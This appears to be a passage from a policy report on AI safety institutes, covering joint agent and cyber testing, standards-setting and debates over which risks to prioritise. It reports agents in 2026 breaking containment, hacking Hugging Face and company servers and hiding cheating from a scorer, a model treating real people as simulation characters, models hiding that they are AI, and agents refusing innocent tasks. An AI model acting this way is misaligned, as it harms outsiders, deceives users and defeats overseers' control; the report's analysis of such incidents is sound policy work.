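| Model | Role | Measure | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed weights) | Agent | Tasks passed | 33–57% | 46% |
| B (smaller, open weights) | Agent | Tasks passed | 14–35% | 23% |
| C (large, closed weights) | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 15–36% | 23% |
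| D (smaller, open weights) | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 23–41% | 28% |

The pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools, as well as by doing something harmful. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The best results were still far below the 99 per cent that models had reached in parts of the earlier conversation test. This suggests that safeguards work less well when models act as agents than when they hold conversations, but it is not proof, because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

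The comparison between languages is also weak. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points. English did slightly better overall, but only with Model A.

The automated judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators, though stricter in Mandarin. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. They disagreed with the annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer that relies on automatic grading could therefore miss harmful behaviour in the languages its staff are least likely to speak.

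Some agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented personal details for a US social security number application, then advised using "such simulations responsibly". A year later, Mythos 5 treated real people as characters in an exercise.

For the cyber-attack tests, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but warns that this might not hold for more capable models. The UK institute's results from summer 2026 confirmed the warning, so a standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens would have been out of date within about a year.

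The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

### Who controls a joint test

Some members of the network have more control over its joint testing exercises than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, adding risks such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method.

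Lack of money does not fully explain this division, because Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any of the exercises. France and South Korea, by contrast, ran their own variations on the agent tests. The public records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. India was not a member of the network, so it could not influence how the network tested Hindi and Telugu.

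Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of a test. This would cost more and might make results less consistent, but it would teach institutes to repeat a test without help. As of November 2026, the researchers had found no joint exercise published after the one on agents.

### Does the network write standards?

The network's ten members agree on its documents without a ballot of national standards bodies, so the documents are not standards in the strict sense. China and India, which have votes in ISO, have no say in the network. The network has not claimed to replace the formal standards process, and it cannot do so for countries that want one.

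The network's guide could still become normal practice before any standard exists. A testing firm that needs a method in 2027 can download the guide for free instead of waiting years for a standards committee. According to the guide, the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so an evaluator working for a company that has signed the code might follow the guide to help show that its tests meet that requirement. Countries outside the network would then be affected by choices they had no part in making.

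The network will help prepare formal standards only if its members take its work to SC 42. After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI wrote of the need to coordinate with standards bodies, but the next step it announced was more guidance from the network itself, especially on agents. Japan's institute is well placed to take the work to SC 42, since its staff work in both groups and SC 42 already has projects on AI testing and red teaming. The network's rules on reporting settings, keeping logs and stating uncertainty are the most suitable for standardization, because its members have not agreed on methods for measuring loss of control or manipulation.

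## Whether institutes and standards bodies should focus on these risks

Members of the international network can share test methods while disagreeing about which risks matter most. Critics have challenged the institutes more on their priorities than on their methods. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that the first institutes were too specialised. Some critics thought the institutes might neglect national competitiveness and innovation, while others thought they might neglect fairness and bias.

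### The case for concentrating on severe risks

Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK institute, defended its narrow focus at a Stanford symposium in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, he argued that AI risks depend heavily on context and that no single institution could handle them all. Creating one to do so "would be like duplicating government itself". On this view, a financial regulator deals with AI in lending and a medical regulator with AI in diagnosis, while the institute studies the dangers of frontier models that no other body is equipped to examine.

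Supporters give several reasons for spending public money on those dangers. One is that the worst outcomes could be permanent. A bank that finds its loan software discriminates can correct it and pay compensation, but nobody can recall an engineered virus or downloaded model weights. It makes sense to pay for information before a mistake of that kind, because it is of little use afterwards.

The speed of progress strengthens this argument. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports figures from the letter that the UK institute's directors sent the prime minister in November. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own had been doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February the doubling time was under five months, or more than five times a year. Longer tasks don't automatically mean more damage,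 but an institute that waited for a year of crime statistics would base its advice on models much weaker than the ones criminals were using by then.

Another reason is that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer £10 million and prevents £100 million of expected damage, of which only £5 million would fall on the developer. Society gains from the safeguard, but the developer saves £5 million by leaving it out. Public research can strengthen this incentive by finding cheaper safeguards and showing customers and ministers which products lack them. Supporters also point out that governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and attacks.

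These arguments don't support all three priorities equally. Classified knowledge matters for biological weapons and cyber-attacks but has little to do with whether a chatbot changes voters' minds. Companies also under-invest in preventing discrimination, since a firm that sells tenant-screening software doesn't bear the loss when a family is wrongly refused a home. And a person who loses a home or a job may never recover. Of the three priorities, the case for special treatment is weakest for manipulation. Its measured effects on opinion mostly faded within months, and universities can do much of the research. The better reasons for an institute to study it are that a government body may get to test models before release, and that an AI system able to deceive people could use that skill to escape oversight.

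### What the focus leaves out

The British government's decision in February 2025 to drop bias from the institute's work drew immediate objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told Fortune (2025) that AI has "well-established harms" related to bias, discrimination and privacy, and that the government no longer seemed to consider bias a priority. UKTN (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" because it moved attention from bias and transparency to crime and national security.

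Critics argue first that these harms are already happening, so nobody has to estimate their probability. People lose jobs, loans and benefits because of faulty software, and they are often those least able to challenge a decision. Each case is small compared with an imagined catastrophe, but there are many of them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Its examples of present harm include damage to mental health and a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have escalated into warfare.

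Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real risks, such as the upheaval AI could cause by changing how people work and communicate. Neither the UK institute's agenda for 2025 nor the US centre's function list has a heading for jobs, privacy or consumer protection.

The government answered that other officials would deal with bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said his department was already doing so through its work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination. He did not deny that the harm was real. There is also a good practical argument for specialising. Even Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want a wider mandate for the institute, warn against overstretching its technical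 staff and think it should work only where it can add something unique.

Specialisation is a good defence only if somebody else does the remaining work, and Britain's record on that is poor. Helping people invent remedies for bias is different from checking whether systems in use are biased. Fortune asked the government who might monitor bias in the institute's place and had received no reply when it published. The department that Kyle said was handling the matter closed in July 2026. Two months later, Parliament's human rights committee found that no single body coordinated the regulators involved.

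It is less clear that concern about catastrophe takes attention away from present harms across government. The human rights committee published its report in September 2026, during an intense public argument about runaway agents, so Parliament was able to consider both. Within a single institute, the two compete more directly, because a researcher who spends a month testing for bias can't spend the same month on cyber-attacks.

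### The civil rights coalition's comments

The most detailed proposal for a wider focus came from the 18 American groups that commented on NIST's benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, on 31 March 2026. The groups, led by NFHA, noted that housing authorities, courts, benefits agencies and healthcare systems were already using AI. They argued that developers often treat evaluation frameworks as targets. If official advice on testing omits discrimination, developers will improve what it covers and may leave discrimination as it is.

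The groups asked NIST to include tests for two legal concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. A model that suggests different streets to two house-buyers who differ only in race is an example of disparate treatment. Disparate impact is a worse outcome for one group even though the system applies the same rule to everyone. For example, a model that recommends homes close to a buyer's current address might keep Black buyers out of districts that excluded their parents, even if it has no information about anyone's race.

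They also wanted testers to report results separately for each protected group. Suppose a model gives correct answers to 95 per cent of 900 benefit claimants from a majority group and 60 per cent of 100 claimants from a minority. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent, which hides the poor results for the minority. The institutes apply the same reasoning in their own multilingual tests, since a good average across languages can hide a failure in one of them, such as Telugu.

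NFHA and the other groups proposed a stricter tier of evaluation for housing, lending, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, child welfare and education. This tier would add civil rights benchmarks, documented human oversight and mandatory monitoring after deployment. Testers would have to treat discriminatory output as a form of worst-case behaviour wherever civil rights law applies. The groups also asked NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when a test finds harm, and to tell technical staff to involve their legal and compliance colleagues when deciding what to measure.

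Some of these requests are too demanding. AI 800-2 is voluntary, so NIST could recommend monitoring but not require it. Public benchmarks for seven fields would also take a large share of the US centre's $10 million budget, and the groups acknowledge that researchers have not yet turned many civil rights concerns into tests. Other requests would take little work. A paragraph on reporting results by group would suit any guide to measurement, and NIST could add it without moving staff from work on cyber-attacks. An institute therefore faces more of a choice between severe risks and discrimination when it assigns staff than when it writes guidance.

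### Whether loss of control is too speculative

Other critics think even the existing focus is too wide. The US centre's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" reflects this view. Carvao (2025) described the centre's renaming in June 2025 as a move from safety to "secure innovation". Brookings, an American think tank, has similarly called for a permanent federal agency to assess models for "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety.

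The principle behind this position is sensible because when a test can demonstrate a danger, officials can later check whether their spending has reduced it. They can't check predictions about future systems this way, and a body whose budget depends on a feared disaster has little reason to conclude that the fear was exaggerated. Some critics on the left also suspect a commercial motive and call the alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps AI companies by exaggerating AI's power. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) replies that the hype and the dangers are both real. That seems right, because a warning that suits a company's interests can still be true.

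Incidents in 2026 changed the evidence on these risks. The UK institute had its own incident in July. Between May and July, OpenAI agents in training or testing found ways to communicate with one another, reach the internet, and hack the AI platform Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own servers. Fernández-Macías (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* that around 1,200 agents broke their containment. Breese also cites reports that agents built by American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

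Fernández-Macías nevertheless rejects the idea that the agents rebelled. In his view, they had no goals of their own and broke out to complete their assigned tasks. They even tried to hide their cheating from a scorer that did not exist. Researchers similarly found that a strong drive to finish the task was the most likely explanation for Mythos 5's behavior in the UK institute's incident. It therefore helps to separate three claims that people often discuss as "loss of control".

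| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents can break their limits and act against outsiders without instructions to do so | Strong, from several incidents |
| Agents do this in pursuit of goals of their own | Weak, since a drive to finish the task explains the known cases |
| People could permanently lose the ability to stop such systems | No known case, and experts are very uncertain |

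The weakness of the second claim matters less than it may seem, because an agent that attacks a company's servers harms the company even if the agent was trying to be helpful. People can also lose control of a system that is still pursuing an assigned goal. Given these incidents, research on containment, monitoring and agents' tendencies addresses risks that are "demonstrable" even in a narrow sense.

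Research on permanent loss of control still depends on forecasts. In their November letter, the UK institute's directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported, but they also stressed their uncertainty. On a rough calculation, if losing control of an AI system would do £100 billion of damage, the institute would justify its whole annual budget of £66 million by lowering the chance of that loss by 0.066 percentage points, or about one in 1,500. Nobody can measure such a small change, and anyone could justify almost any budget by inventing a larger disaster. But the calculation is a fair reply to people who would spend nothing because the probability is low.

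People who accept the evidence still disagree about the remedy. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and look for a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. A security engineer might instead blame weak containment and fix the network. Both groups have reason to support better isolation and monitoring. They are more likely to disagree about research into how training produces such behaviour. That research would matter most if containment eventually failed.

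### Models, products and company decisions

Another objection is that institutes test the wrong thing. Whether a hospital's chatbot harms a patient depends on its instructions, the records it can open, the nurse who reads its answers and what happens when she disagrees. None of this is in place when an institute tests the underlying model before release. Even small changes can matter. In a British benchmark, a one-sentence instruction made most models hide that they were AI. On this view, public money would do more good if it were spent on inspecting products in use and helping the people who run them. The civil rights groups used the same reasoning when they asked for field tests and monitoring after deployment.

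Some writers apply a similar argument to the accidents of 2026. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects to calling the Hugging Face agents "rogue" because doing so treats their autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. He calls an agent's freedom to choose how to do its task "delegated discretion", since a company decided to grant it. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on model behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up helping the company defend itself. By early November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the breach. Bodies like these can ask who approved a test and what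 that person knew, information that benchmarks cannot provide.

But model tests can help such an investigation. If an institute has published evidence that a model attacks outsiders in simulations, the model's developer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a real attack. The UK institute's report on its own incident covered both the agents' behaviour and the staff's mistakes.

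The argument for working downstream is strong for hospital chatbots and hiring software, where the setting determines most of the risk. It is much weaker when harm happens before there is a product. Inspecting OpenAI's customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were still in training or testing. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* argued that risks were emerging earlier, during the development of AI itself. Testers may therefore need to start work on cyber capabilities and loss of control before the usual pre-release check.

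### Testing in place of law

Some supporters of regulation worry that a successful institute makes it easier for ministers to avoid legislating. When asked what the government is doing about AI, a minister can point to a respected team of scientists that costs little and offends no company. The public may then assume that somebody could stop a dangerous model, although nobody in Britain has that power.

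The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's findings support part of the worry, though it didn't accuse ministers of doing this deliberately. The MPs wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The first gap they listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or any threshold for risk. The institute can measure how far a model gets through a simulated attack, but no British law sets a limit, so in practice the developer decides what is acceptable.

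The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has been reluctant to legislate. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026 he said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this was an overstatement, according to Breese. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law also does little about a model built abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

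The institute may not be the reason Britain has no frontier AI law. The US Congress has not passed one either, though the American centre is much smaller and less prominent. The UK institute has also given supporters of legislation some of their best evidence, including its incident report and its directors' letter. A law also needs people who can apply it, and the EU AI Office began enforcement with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit.

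The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants both testing and law. It proposes targeted rules for known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and says that none of these would be enough alone. The digital rights would help address the criticism that the institute's focus is too narrow. Other critics fear that the focus on safety will hold back innovation, according to Digital Watch. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute in 2024, argued the opposite, saying that "safety drives innovation".

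### Whether standards would be premature

Even when a risk is important, standards bodies also have to consider whether anyone knows how to measure it well yet. An institute can abandon a bad test within a month, but a bad standard can remain in contracts and laws for years.

The UK's AI Security Institute favours a gradual approach. In October 2026 it proposed to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said that it was not seeking to impose requirements. Politicians want to move faster. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Andy Burnham also wants G20 governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. A document that the G20 endorses could carry great political weight without being a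 formal standard.

A measurement is ready for a standard when different teams get similar results, the results are informative about harm outside the test, and the method is likely to still be useful by the time the standard is written. Parts of the institutes' work meet these conditions, but the conditions are not fully met for any risk.

| Risk | Ready, or nearly ready | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
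| Misuse | Rules for reporting attempts, settings and computing limits in cyber tests | Agreed measures of uplift, and a level of uplift that is too high |
| Loss of control | Practices for containment, logging and incident response | Tests of how often a model would misbehave when it may recognise the test |
| Manipulation | Tests of whether a system admits to being AI | A measure that separates manipulation from honest persuasion |

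The slow pace of standards-setting is a particular problem for tests of capability. An ISO standard takes about three years to develop. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 150-fold in that time. The trend may not last, but tasks that were hard for models when the committee started would probably be easy for them by the time the standard was published.

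A standard issued too early can also give false reassurance. Customers may think a certificate means that a model is safe, when it means only that the model passed a test its developer could prepare for. Similarly, NFHA warned that a system may do well on existing benchmarks because they miss many patterns of discrimination, not because the system is fair.

Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks. Meanwhile, each developer chooses its own tests and acceptable level of risk, so a buyer can't easily compare two models. In Europe, providers of frontier models lack the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give them. And if committees write standards only for what is easy to measure, companies may treat everything else as unimportant.

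The best course is to standardise procedures now and wait to standardise thresholds and tests of tendencies until researchers can defend them. ISO already publishes technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and a committee could use one for reporting cyber tests or recording incidents. Even then, governments can't leave thresholds to a standards committee, because deciding what chance of disaster is acceptable is a political choice.

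### Facts, values and the division of labour

Many of these arguments continue because people answer one kind of question with evidence about another. More research can settle disputes about facts, but not how a government should weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a certain injustice. A dispute about the division of labour can be settled by deciding who does the work and who pays for it, without more research or agreement on values.

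| Dispute | Kind | What would help to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents harm outsiders without instructions to do so? | Fact | The incidents of 2026 have largely settled it |
| Do tests of models predict harm from products? | Fact | A comparison of test results with later incidents |
| Does work on severe risks reduce work on discrimination? | Fact | Staffing and spending across government, before and after 2025 |
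| How much should a government spend on unlikely disasters? | Value | A public decision by elected politicians |
| How much risk is acceptable in return for AI's benefits? | Value | Thresholds that a legislature has debated |
| Who should check AI systems for bias? | Division of labour | A named body with staff, powers and a budget |
| Who should investigate a company's decisions after an incident? | Division of labour | A regulator that can demand documents and use an institute's findings |

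The British dispute over bias fits more than one of these categories. Kyle treated it as a question of which team should do the work. Birtwistle suspected that the government cared less about harm from bias than it had before. A minister could have answered him by naming a body to monitor bias and giving it a budget, while the institute continued to study the risks of weapons and cyber-attacks.
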